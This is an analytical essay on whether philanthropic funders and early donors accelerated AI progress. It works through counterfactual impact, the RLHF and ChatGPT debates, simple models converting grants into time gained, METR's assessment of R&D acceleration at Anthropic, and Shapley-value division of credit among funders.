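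Another way is to look at what happens to a field when an important researcher dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars lived on. After a star's death, former collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to produce highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

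This suggests that a field can do without even its best people, but may then go in a different direction. If Amodei and his colleagues had never worked on language models, OpenAI might have used its computers for robots and video games, and progress towards AGI could have been slower or faster. The study probably makes star scientists look more replaceable than OpenAI's researchers were, because its subjects worked in established fields where plenty of outsiders were ready to move in. In 2018, very few people wanted to spend a lot of money on a language model, and no eminent scientist was keeping the others out.

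### Mechanize and the staff of grantees

A funder can also affect the pace of AI through what a grantee's staff do after they leave. The clearest recent case is Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts progress in AI. *Announcing Epoch* names Tamay Besiroglu among its seven founding members and describes working closely with Open Philanthropy, which also became Epoch's main funder. In April 2025 Besiroglu left with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start Mechanize. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company's aim was the "full automation of all work". Mechanize makes simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise people's jobs.

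Critics in the safety movement saw this as a repeat of what had happened with Anthropic. One complained that Open Philanthropy had paid the founders' salaries while they developed their ideas about automation. The same critic had to withdraw a suggestion that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded the start-up. Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that the three founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk.

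What the funder caused depends on two probabilities:

funder's share = (1 − chance that the founders would have done it without the grantee) × (1 − share of the work that others would have done)

Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that Mechanize's three founders would have started a similar company if Epoch had never existed, and that without Mechanize, other firms would have supplied nine-tenths of what it supplies. The funder then accounts for 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent, of the company's contribution. These numbers are invented, but a funder would find it hard to justify an estimate of zero, because Epoch brought the founders together and gave them a reputation for understanding AI, both of which help when starting a company.

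Whether the funder is to blame is a separate question. An organisation can't control its former employees, and it would be unreasonable to hold a funder responsible for everything they do later. It is fairer to ask whether the funder could have foreseen this. Barnett's views were public before he left, so a funder that wanted only people who shared its worries could have found out that he didn't. But Epoch's forecasts are useful partly because its staff disagree with one another, and a funder that insisted on one view of AI risk might have funded worse research.

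The founders' defence is that the technology is coming whatever they do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that machines will inevitably replace human workers entirely, and that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Drago (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Even if the founders are right about where AI is heading, their argument doesn't answer the critics' objection that they are speeding it up.

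### Discoveries made twice

The argument that methods would have appeared anyway is much older than AI. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by more than one person is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three to nine.

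Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too, if those others hadn't stopped work when they read that someone had got there first. He still thought individual scientists mattered. By his count, the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made, so none of these depended on him alone, but it took about 30 other people to make them.

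A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person can't show how common such discoveries are, because nobody knows how many other ideas occurred to only one person and would otherwise have waited decades. It also groups discoveries made days apart with those made years apart, even though estimating acceleration means estimating the length of that gap.

### Was RLHF inevitable?

The argument over methods has centred on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Christiano and Amodei developed RLHF at OpenAI with colleagues there and at DeepMind, and published it in 2017. They wanted it for alignment, but it also helped turn language models into products. Open Philanthropy's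 grant helped support OpenAI.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF research had done little harm. He thought RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because imitation learning (training a model to copy good answers) worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more important, someone else became more certain to develop it. He had wanted to develop it early so that researchers could move on to harder alignment problems that build on it.

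Habryka was astonished to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He wrote that, in the time between the two, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF team, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. He also remembered supporters of RLHF telling him that their work was valuable because it would not otherwise happen, which contradicts the claim that it was harmless because it would have happened anyway.

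Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen. He said his team had done it before it was worth much money, and others would have done it once it was. This is consistent, but it means the head start was useful only if researchers used it to make progress on alignment. Christiano admitted that he had expected more ambitious methods of human oversight to start working on fairly small models, and had underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. If researchers had to wait for larger models anyway, the head start achieved less than he had hoped.

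The two of them also disagreed about what made ChatGPT successful. Christiano credited its free and simple chat window, its training as a conversational assistant, and the public's ignorance of how much language models had improved. He had seen comparisons that showed modest differences between two OpenAI models, the later of which used RLHF. But OpenAI had trained the earlier model on answers that people had rated highly, so both models used human ratings, and comparing them can't show how a model would have done without any.

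In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued from this that the alternatives to RLHF didn't produce a product a company could sell. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, which Google's LaMDA didn't do even though it was trained without RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that without RLHF, Sydney would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT.

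Nobody needed to discover RLHF again after 2017, so how quickly other labs adopted it is better evidence than whether any of them discovered it independently. DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings, two months before ChatGPT, so Habryka overlooked at least one case. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped to lead that project. In more than five years, the best-known labs to build chatbots this way were OpenAI, where researchers had developed the method, and two labs that had hired people from OpenAI. Christiano can explain this by saying that the others were waiting until models were good enough for RLHF to be worthwhile, and Habryka by saying that they didn't see its value. Either way, someone would very probably have used RLHF within a year or two of ChatGPT's release date, which still leaves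 room for a delay of many months.

### Does it matter that others would have done it?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from a small AI safety company, argues that "others would do it" understates the harm of accelerating AI. Conjecture's reasoning is that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them, and very few people worked at the frontier of AI before ChatGPT. For example, Conjecture says a small circle of hobbyists knew the trick of asking a model to reason step by step a few years before the labs began training models to do it.

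Conjecture also argues that small steps made early have large effects later, because progress in AI is roughly exponential. This confuses a gap in capabilities with a gap in time. Suppose, as an illustration, that capabilities double every year and that a discovery raises them by 10 percent today. AI then reaches every later level about 50 days sooner:

log₂(1.1) × 365 ≈ 50

After ten years the gap in capabilities has grown about a thousandfold, but the gap in time is still 50 days. If someone else would have made the same discovery three months later, the lead disappears after three months, and a dangerous system ten years away arrives no sooner. An early step has a lasting effect only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting researchers and investment. ChatGPT attracted both, so Conjecture's conclusion may be right for RLHF even though its general argument is wrong.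 Habryka and Christiano both ended up measuring ChatGPT's effect in weeks.

Conjecture's better objection is that if every alignment researcher speeds up AI a little on the grounds that others would do it anyway, the small effects add up. The reply that others would have done it works only to the extent that those others are independent. If Christiano had not developed RLHF, Irving or Amodei might have. That makes Christiano replaceable, but not the whole group, so a funder that supports most of the group can't count its members as substitutes for one another. Tallinn has similarly conceded that criticism of his investments in AI labs is fair if one judges the policy that he and investors like him all follow.

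## Converting extra money and people into time

Once an evaluator has estimated how much a grant added and how much of the work others would have done anyway, the result is in dollars or researchers. The charge against the funders is that they made AI progress happen sooner, so the evaluator needs a model of how research input turns into progress to convert that result into time.

### A simple conversion rule

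Let R be everything a field has spent on research so far, and let R grow at a rate g a year. The field is then spending gR a year. A one-off net addition A lets it spend now what it would otherwise have needed A/(gR) years to spend:

time gained ≈ A ÷ (gR) years

The time gained is roughly how long the field takes to spend the same sum. For example, if a field has spent $100 million in total and now spends $40 million a year, g is 0.4. A net addition of $2 million is a twentieth of a year's spending, so it brings the next level of capabilities forward by 18 days.

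This rule still holds when returns diminish. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so the second billion dollars may produce half as much progress as the first. But that is true with or without the grant, and the time gained depends only on how much sooner the field reaches a spending total it would have reached anyway. Diminishing returns do explain why spending has to keep growing to hold the pace of progress steady, and as spending grows, the same $2 million saves less time.

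Two other things do reduce the estimated speedup. A lab that doubles its staff overnight won't double its output that month, because the new people duplicate one another's work and queue for the same computers. Some progress also comes from outside the field's own spending, such as when demand from video games makes chips cheaper. An evaluator can allow for both by multiplying the estimate by a factor between zero and one. If growth in research spending drives only a third of a field's progress, and the rest would have happened at the same pace anyway, the factor is a third and the 18 days become six.

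### Gains that fade and gains that last

Whether the 18 days survive depends on what determines later spending.

Suppose outside forces, such as interest rates or the number of chips that factories can make, fix the growth of the field's spending. The field then stays $2 million ahead. Five years later it is spending $296 million a year, so $2 million covers only two and a half days of spending. The time gained halves every 21 months because annual spending, R, doubles in that time.

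Now suppose investors fund a field in proportion to its results. A field that is 2 percent ahead then attracts 2 percent more money, so it stays 2 percent ahead and reaches every later level 18 days early.

Reality is presumably somewhere in between. If s is the share of spending growth that responds to progress, the gain after t years is:

A/(gR) × e^(−(1 − s)gt)

Here R is the total at the time of the grant. The table continues the illustration.

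| What determines later spending | Gain at first | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forces only (s = 0) | 18 days | 2.5 days | 8 hours |
| Half and half (s = 0.5) | 18 days | 6.7 days | 2.5 days |
| Progress only (s = 1) | 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |

The history of AI gives some support to both extremes. Microsoft and Google both held back until they saw results. But chip factories and power stations take a long time to build, however impressive the latest model is.

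### How much time did ChatGPT gain?

The most detailed public attempt at this kind of conversion is an early 2023 exchange under Christiano's post on RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this "totally unreasonable". He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much. He also thought it would make more sense to ask how much money had been moved forward in time, and by how long.

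Habryka based his estimate on total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total could swing by half from year to year, and thought about half of that swing depended on which products took off. That came to $50 billion to $125 billion, and he attributed 8 to 20 percent of it to ChatGPT. Another participant thought the total was too high. For four large companies to invest $50 billion each, each would have to hire and equip about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000.

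Much of the dispute was about what counts as AI investment. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, which was only 2 to 5 percent of the total. He guessed that raising total investment by that much would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI development in other ways, and estimated overall that OpenAI could have delayed AI by one to four weeks by not releasing it.

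Under the rule, with g at 0.4, raising R by 2 to 5 percent gains 18 to 46 days. Christiano's one to two weeks is roughly a third of that, so he implicitly assumed that progress responds to money about a third as strongly as it does under the rule. He said his guess depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth came from outside, how quickly returns diminished and how important skilled people were, any of which could account for the difference.

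His guess for a single year fits the same pattern. When g is 0.4, the latest year accounts for about 33 percent of everything spent so far, so adding 2 to 5 percent to that year raises R by 0.7 to 1.6 percent. This gains 6 to 15 days at full strength and 2 to 5 days at a third of full strength. The latter is less than a week, as he guessed.

Habryka's final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the $10 billion would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, which made it three to five times as effective as the average dollar in AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between labs far worse. With the three-to-five-times multiplier applied for one year, the rule at full strength gives about 3 to 11 weeks. Reaching 16 weeks therefore requires either a worse race or a stronger response to money.

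These were quick judgements made within months of ChatGPT's release, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his. The percentages can't be assumed to hold today, because $10 billion is now only about 1.2 percent of what five technology companies planned to spend on capital assets in 2026.

### Three to five months for Anthropic

In another 2023 discussion, about a proposed playbook for reducing the risks of AI, a commenter made a larger guess, estimating that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months. The commenter wrote that no other company had yet released models as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so OpenAI could have relaxed without Anthropic. The estimate was based mostly on the commenter's belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic.

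The playbook's author replied that releasing a product some months early gives little reason to think transformative AI will arrive earlier by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers and Google's would have kept working. They had enough money to go at nearly full speed for the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it came out.

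The commenter thought three to five months was, if anything, too low, because an early release also brings in talent, investment and orders for chips, and AI then helps build better AI. The author couldn't see how this would push the total above the original head start. All of those things were going to happen before transformative AI anyway, and if each happened three months early, transformative AI would arrive three months early too.

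The author is right about this if progress depends only on what the field has already achieved. Even a process that feeds on itself then just runs through the same stages earlier, as in the bottom row of the table above. A gain can grow only if something tied to the calendar slows progress. Suppose a law will halve the speed of AI development from a fixed date. A lab that starts three months ahead gets three more months of work done at the old speed before then. Without the head start, that work would have taken six months under the law.

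The two of them also made different assumptions about spending. The author described two models of investment. In one, hype had already reached its maximum and only time limited the flow of money and people, so an earlier ChatGPT would bring the whole boom forward. In the other, investment followed the visible capabilities of the latest AI models, so ChatGPT's release date would hardly matter as long as GPT-4's release date stayed the same. The author guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

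Three to five months therefore looks like an upper limit on the acceleration from the releases the commenter had in mind. That figure is for the existence of a whole company, and Tallinn's share of a funding round would account for only part of it.

### Converting people into time

Newer models separate researchers' labour from the computing power they use. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double a lab's overall progress. Cotra works at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, but she was giving her own view.

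Models improve partly because labs train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so making the methods improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up, she got a range of four to nine times. But a lab that speeds up also uses up its easy ideas sooner, so after some months it needs even more labour. She settled on roughly ten times, though she was quite unsure of this figure.

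Cotra was writing about labour supplied by AI, but the same reasoning applies to human researchers. For a small change, her figures imply that better methods account for a half to two-thirds of progress and that a 2 percent increase in labour makes methods improve about 1 percent faster. A field with 2 percent more researchers would then progress 0.5 to 0.7 percent faster, gaining about two days a year. Spending 2 percent more on everything would gain seven days by the simple rule. Adding people without adding computers therefore gains between a quarter and a third as much time as increasing all spending by the same percentage.

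We can use this to test Greenblatt's guess that staff with effective altruist motives at OpenAI brought AI forward by six months to three years. Suppose they did it over six years and purely through their labour. They would have had to increase the whole field's effective research labour by about 30 percent throughout that period to gain six months, and triple or quadruple it to gain three years. No group of recruits at one lab tripled the field's effective research labour, so labour alone can't explain the upper end of his guess.

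### The 2017 grant

All the grant figures in this part are illustrative. They are based on a net addition of $6 million, which is what remains if other donors would have replaced 80 percent of the money. The $6 million is treated as a single sum, and g stays at 0.4.

| What the $6 million is compared with | Yearly spending (gR) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion spent by the whole field so far | $1.2 billion | 1.8 days |
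| $1 trillion spent by the whole field so far | $400 billion | 8 minutes |
| OpenAI's own spending | $32 million | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's own spending, with no replacement | $32 million | 11 months |

The first two rows differ because they assume different things about later spending. The $3 billion represents what the field had spent by about 2017. If spending followed progress from then on, the field kept its 1.8-day lead. The $1 trillion is roughly what the field might have spent by now. If outside forces fixed spending all along, the extra $6 million never grew, and the field now spends that much in eight minutes.

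The last two rows give OpenAI's gain, and the field's may be smaller. Suppose the grant lets OpenAI reach some level of capabilities on 1 March instead of ten weeks later, on 10 May. If another lab would have reached that level on 31 March anyway, the field gains only 30 days. With no replacement, OpenAI gains eleven months, but the field still gains 30 days. If the other lab was already ahead, the field gains nothing directly, although the leader may hurry when OpenAI gets closer.

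The gap to the next lab therefore limits both figures, and that gap must have varied a great deal. Google took more than two years after GPT-3 to commit to a giant model, so if the grant brought GPT-3 forward, the field may have gained nearly as much time as OpenAI did. When several labs were pursuing the same result, the gap could easily have been a few weeks.

The 1.8-day and ten-week estimates are roughly proportional to the money involved. OpenAI's $32 million a year is 2.7 percent of $1.2 billion, and 2.7 percent of ten weeks is about 1.8 days. The 1.8-day figure assumes that a dollar at OpenAI did no more for progress than the average dollar spent on AI. If it did three to five times as much, as Habryka guessed for money aimed at AGI, the field gained five to nine days.

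The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 1.8 days.

| Assumption | Range tried | Time gained | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of progress to money | A third to full strength | 0.6 to 1.8 days | 3 |
| Growth rate g | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.9 to 3.7 days | 4 |
| Value of a dollar at OpenAI | 1 to 5 times the average | 1.8 to 9 days | 5 |
| Replacement rate | 90% to 0% | 0.9 to 9 days | 10 |
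| What the grant is compared with | $1 trillion to OpenAI alone | 8 minutes to 10 weeks | 12,500 |

The choice of comparison affects the estimate more than all the other inputs combined. An evaluator can therefore narrow the range more by studying how far OpenAI was ahead of the next lab and whether later investment followed its results than by refining the replacement rate.

If the total rose from $3 billion to $1 trillion in nine years, its growth rate was about 0.65 a year, not 0.4, which lowers the estimate from 1.8 days to 1.1. Using the $10 million net addition from the payment-by-payment guesses, instead of $6 million, would raise it to nearly two days.

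### Can anyone measure a speed-up directly?

An evaluator who could directly observe how fast a lab was progressing would not need a model. The most thorough attempt at such observation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was studying how much AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, not the effect of grants, and the company gave it far better data than anyone has about OpenAI in 2017.

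METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

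The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate also depended on how METR analysed the scores. The last column is an illustrative conversion into time.

| Analysis | Speed compared with before | Time gained in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 times | 5 weeks |
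| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 5 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 11 months |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 times | 23 months |

The figure falls when other developers' models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Outsiders would have had even more trouble judging the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. He says the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

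Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI sped up its research differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report allowed that the factor might already be more than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

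Other ways of measuring have their own problems. In February, METR (2026) reported that software developers in an early 2025 trial took 19 percent longer over tasks when they used AI. METR believed that developers had become faster since but couldn't say by how much. It had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers also now ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people answer such questions inaccurately.

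Counting output doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) warns that this isn't eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that each researcher's output must have more than doubled if the code is as good and as concise as before, but notes that others at METR disagree. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

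Even if METR's figure of 1.9 is correct, what caused the speed-up is a separate question. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Karthik Tadepalli is concerned with the computers that researchers use for experiments, not the ones that train the final models. If AI lets researchers come up with more ideas, their employer has a strong reason to buy more computers on which to test them. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

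software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

After allowing for extra computers, he puts AI's share below 50 percent. Of the 11 months gained in a year, AI would account for about nine by METR's guess and less than five and a half by his.

His argument also shows that the answer depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without AI's help. If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is responsible for both the computers and the higher productivity. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, AI is responsible only for the higher productivity.

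Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that some of the faster progress may also have come from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, so that the same effort achieved more. An evaluator who ignored this possibility could credit the people and money of the time with progress that was due to luck.

The 2017 grant is much harder to assess than any of this. The confidence interval for one year at one lab is 1.3 years wide, about 260 times the 1.8 days the grant may have gained. An effect this small will never show up in test scores or release dates, so estimating it requires a model and evidence about each step of the chain.

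### Is a small speed-up a fair price for more work on alignment?

Greenblatt told Laing that he would gladly make the race 0.001 percent faster in return for an OpenAI that was 5 percent more focused on alignment. At the time, neither of them had worked out how much the grant had sped up the race. As a share of ten years of progress, the illustrative eight minutes is well below 0.001 percent, and 1.8 days is about 0.05 percent. Both are below the 0.1 percent that Laing thought was too much. Ten weeks is about 1.9 percent, which is far above it.

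Estimates of the benefit to alignment are just as vague. Laing said he would defer to people closer to the field on how much good an extra focus on alignment does inside a company that is mainly advancing capabilities. A participant in the discussion under Remmelt's post thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. Another pointed out that the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured so far. If the computing power used for training kept growing 4.2-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount.

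We can compare the two sides by expressing both in time. Suppose, again for illustration, that OpenAI does a fifth of the world's alignment research over ten years. If it does 5 percent more, the world gets 1 percent more, or about 36 days' worth. That is 20 times the 1.8 days lost, so Greenblatt's trade looks very good. If the grant instead sped up the whole field by ten weeks, the trade looks bad, because the world loses almost twice as much time as it gains. Greenblatt said the answer was quite sensitive to the numbers.

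This comparison assumes that extra work can make up for lost time. *a note about differential technological development* rejects that assumption and the common argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. Its example is a problem that needs 1,000 years of work. Many people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 years of shareable work done.

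A loss of 1.8 days would be fatal only if the last task was going to finish less than 1.8 days before the deadline. If it is equally likely to finish at any point in a ten-year period around the deadline, the chance of that is about 0.05 percent. On these assumptions, Greenblatt's trade is worth making if OpenAI's extra focus on alignment raises the chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points. Even a 0.05 percent chance of losing all eight billion lives amounts to four million expected deaths.

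## Dividing credit and blame among several funders

The estimates so far consider one grant at a time and hold all other funding fixed, which is the right way to find out what a grant changed. But OpenAI had several early donors, and if an evaluator estimates each donor's effect this way, the sum can be far larger or far smaller than the effect the donors had together.

### Three gifts and a threshold

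Suppose Ruth gives a new lab $40 million, and Saul and Tess give it $30 million each. The lab succeeds if it raises enough and closes if it doesn't. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a donor's counterfactual effect is the result with all three gifts minus the result without that donor's gift.

| The lab needs at least | Ruth's effect | Saul's effect | Tess's effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
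| $60 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $70 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In every row the three gifts together turned failure into success, so their joint effect is 1.

If the lab needs $60 million, any one donor can drop out and the other two will cover it. This is called *overdetermination*. Someone who assessed each donor separately would conclude that none of them had any effect, although the lab would have closed without them.

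Suppose a project needs $100 million and would fall short if any one of its three funders dropped out. This is *joint necessity*, and adding up each funder's effect counts the same success three times. Crediting each of OpenAI's early backers with the company's entire 2026 funding round inflated the total in the same way.

If the lab needs $70 million, the effects do add up to 1, but only because Ruth gets all the credit. The lab can't raise that much without her, but it needs only one of Saul and Tess. Yet Ruth's $40 million would have achieved nothing by itself.

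Each effect in the table is correct by itself, but an effect of zero doesn't mean that a donor played no part.

The funders' separate effects do add up to the total when each extra dollar speeds up AI by the same amount. If every extra million dollars brings AI forward by about seven hours, as in the 1.8-day estimate for the 2017 grant, each donor's effect is proportional to the gift. It is therefore reasonable to add separate estimates of how much several funders sped up the whole field, as long as the gifts are small compared with the field's spending. Thresholds matter more inside a lab, which may need a minimum amount to order computers or keep operating through the winter.

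### Averaging over every order

One way to divide a joint result is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in his 1953 doctoral dissertation. It gives each contributor the average of what they add to every possible group of the others. According to *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), economists usually treat it as a standard for what people ought to receive, under which those who add more to their groups should get more.

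The calculation treats the donors as arriving one at a time. In each order, the donor who brings the total up to the threshold gets the credit. The table lists all six orders.

| Order of arrival | Running total ($ million) | Decisive at $60 million | Decisive at $70 million | Decisive at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Saul, Tess | 40, 70, 100 | Saul | Saul | Tess |
| Ruth, Tess, Saul | 40, 70, 100 | Tess | Tess | Saul |
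| Saul, Ruth, Tess | 30, 70, 100 | Ruth | Ruth | Tess |
| Saul, Tess, Ruth | 30, 60, 100 | Tess | Ruth | Ruth |
| Tess, Ruth, Saul | 30, 70, 100 | Ruth | Ruth | Saul |
| Tess, Saul, Ruth | 30, 60, 100 | Saul | Ruth | Ruth |

At $60 million and at $100 million, each donor is decisive in two orders out of six and gets one third. At $70 million, Ruth is decisive in four orders and gets two thirds, while Saul and Tess get one sixth each.

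With many contributors, listing the orders becomes tedious, and a formula does the same job:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share, n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is what a group S could achieve alone. The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of contributors in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. At $70 million, Ruth makes the difference if she arrives after Saul alone (one sixth of the orders), after Tess alone (one sixth) or after both (one third), which again adds up to two thirds.

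Shapley derived the rule from a few conditions, or axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three and builds the last of these four into its version of efficiency:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what everyone achieved together.
- *Symmetry*: contributors who could swap places without changing what any group achieves get equal shares.
- *Linearity*: a contributor's share of two projects combined is the sum of the shares in each.
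- *Null player*: anyone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes another way to derive it, which replaces linearity with the condition that a contributor who adds more to every group in one situation than in another can't get a smaller share in the first.

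A rule can be unique without being fair. Ruth gave a third more than Saul, but she gets no more credit when the amount needed is $60 million or $100 million, because her extra $10 million doesn't change which groups of funders succeed. Donors who think credit should be proportional to the size of the gift would reject symmetry and divide the credit 40, 30 and 30 percent.

The donors might not agree to these shares either. Economists use the term *core* for the divisions that no group could improve on by acting alone. Serrano shows that the core is empty when any two of three players can win. At $60 million, for example, if each donor got a third, Saul and Tess could leave Ruth out and take half each, but Ruth could then persuade one of them to switch by offering more than half. At $70 million the core contains only the division that gives Ruth everything, and at $100 million it contains every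 division in which nobody's share is negative.

### An investor who pays nothing

Now suppose the lab needs $100 million and a fourth person, Victor, could pay the whole sum. He hasn't paid anything because the other three funded the lab first.

If Victor counts as a contributor, he is decisive whenever he arrives before at least one of the others, which happens in three quarters of the orders. He therefore gets three quarters of the credit, even though he gave no money and the gifts and the lab are the same as before. The three original donors share the credit only when he comes last, so each gets one twelfth.

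An evaluator could instead treat Victor as part of the circumstances in which the three donors acted. If he was certain to step in, the lab would have succeeded without them, so there is no credit or blame to divide among them.

| How the evaluator treats Victor | Each original donor's share | Victor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him out | 1/3 | None |
| Counts him as a contributor | 1/12 | 3/4 |
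| Puts him in the background, certain to pay | 0 | None |
| Puts him in the background, 80 percent likely to pay | 1/15 | None |

In the last row, the lab had an 80 percent chance of succeeding without the three donors, which is the replacement rate in another form. The donors raised that chance to 100 percent, so they have 0.2 of the credit to divide. Anyone dividing credit for OpenAI still has to judge whether other money was available, which the Shapley formula doesn't determine.

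Shares also depend on how the evaluator groups contributors. If Ruth gives half her money through a foundation that is counted separately, the lab that needs $100 million has four necessary contributors instead of three. Each gets a quarter of the credit, so Ruth's total share rises from a third to a half. The same problem arises with Musk, who gave to OpenAI partly through YC Org. An expert witness in Musk's lawsuit left out the other contributors altogether when valuing Musk's part in OpenAI, which gives one donor credit for what others added.

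### The case for Shapley values and the replies

Nuño Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that donors should use Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals. He admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

His main argument concerns two donors with $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project that produces 10. Both donors are necessary to the joint project, so each can claim all 15 units, which is more than the 10 from a separate project. If each maximizes their own counterfactual effect, they choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value in the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximize that would choose the separate projects.

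Sempere also points to overdetermined cases. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so each had a counterfactual effect of zero, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. He applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people copy OpenAI's GPT-2 model and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. None of the ten made any difference, since the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units. This is the best argument for applying it to AI labs and their funders, who can all say that somebody else would have done what they did.

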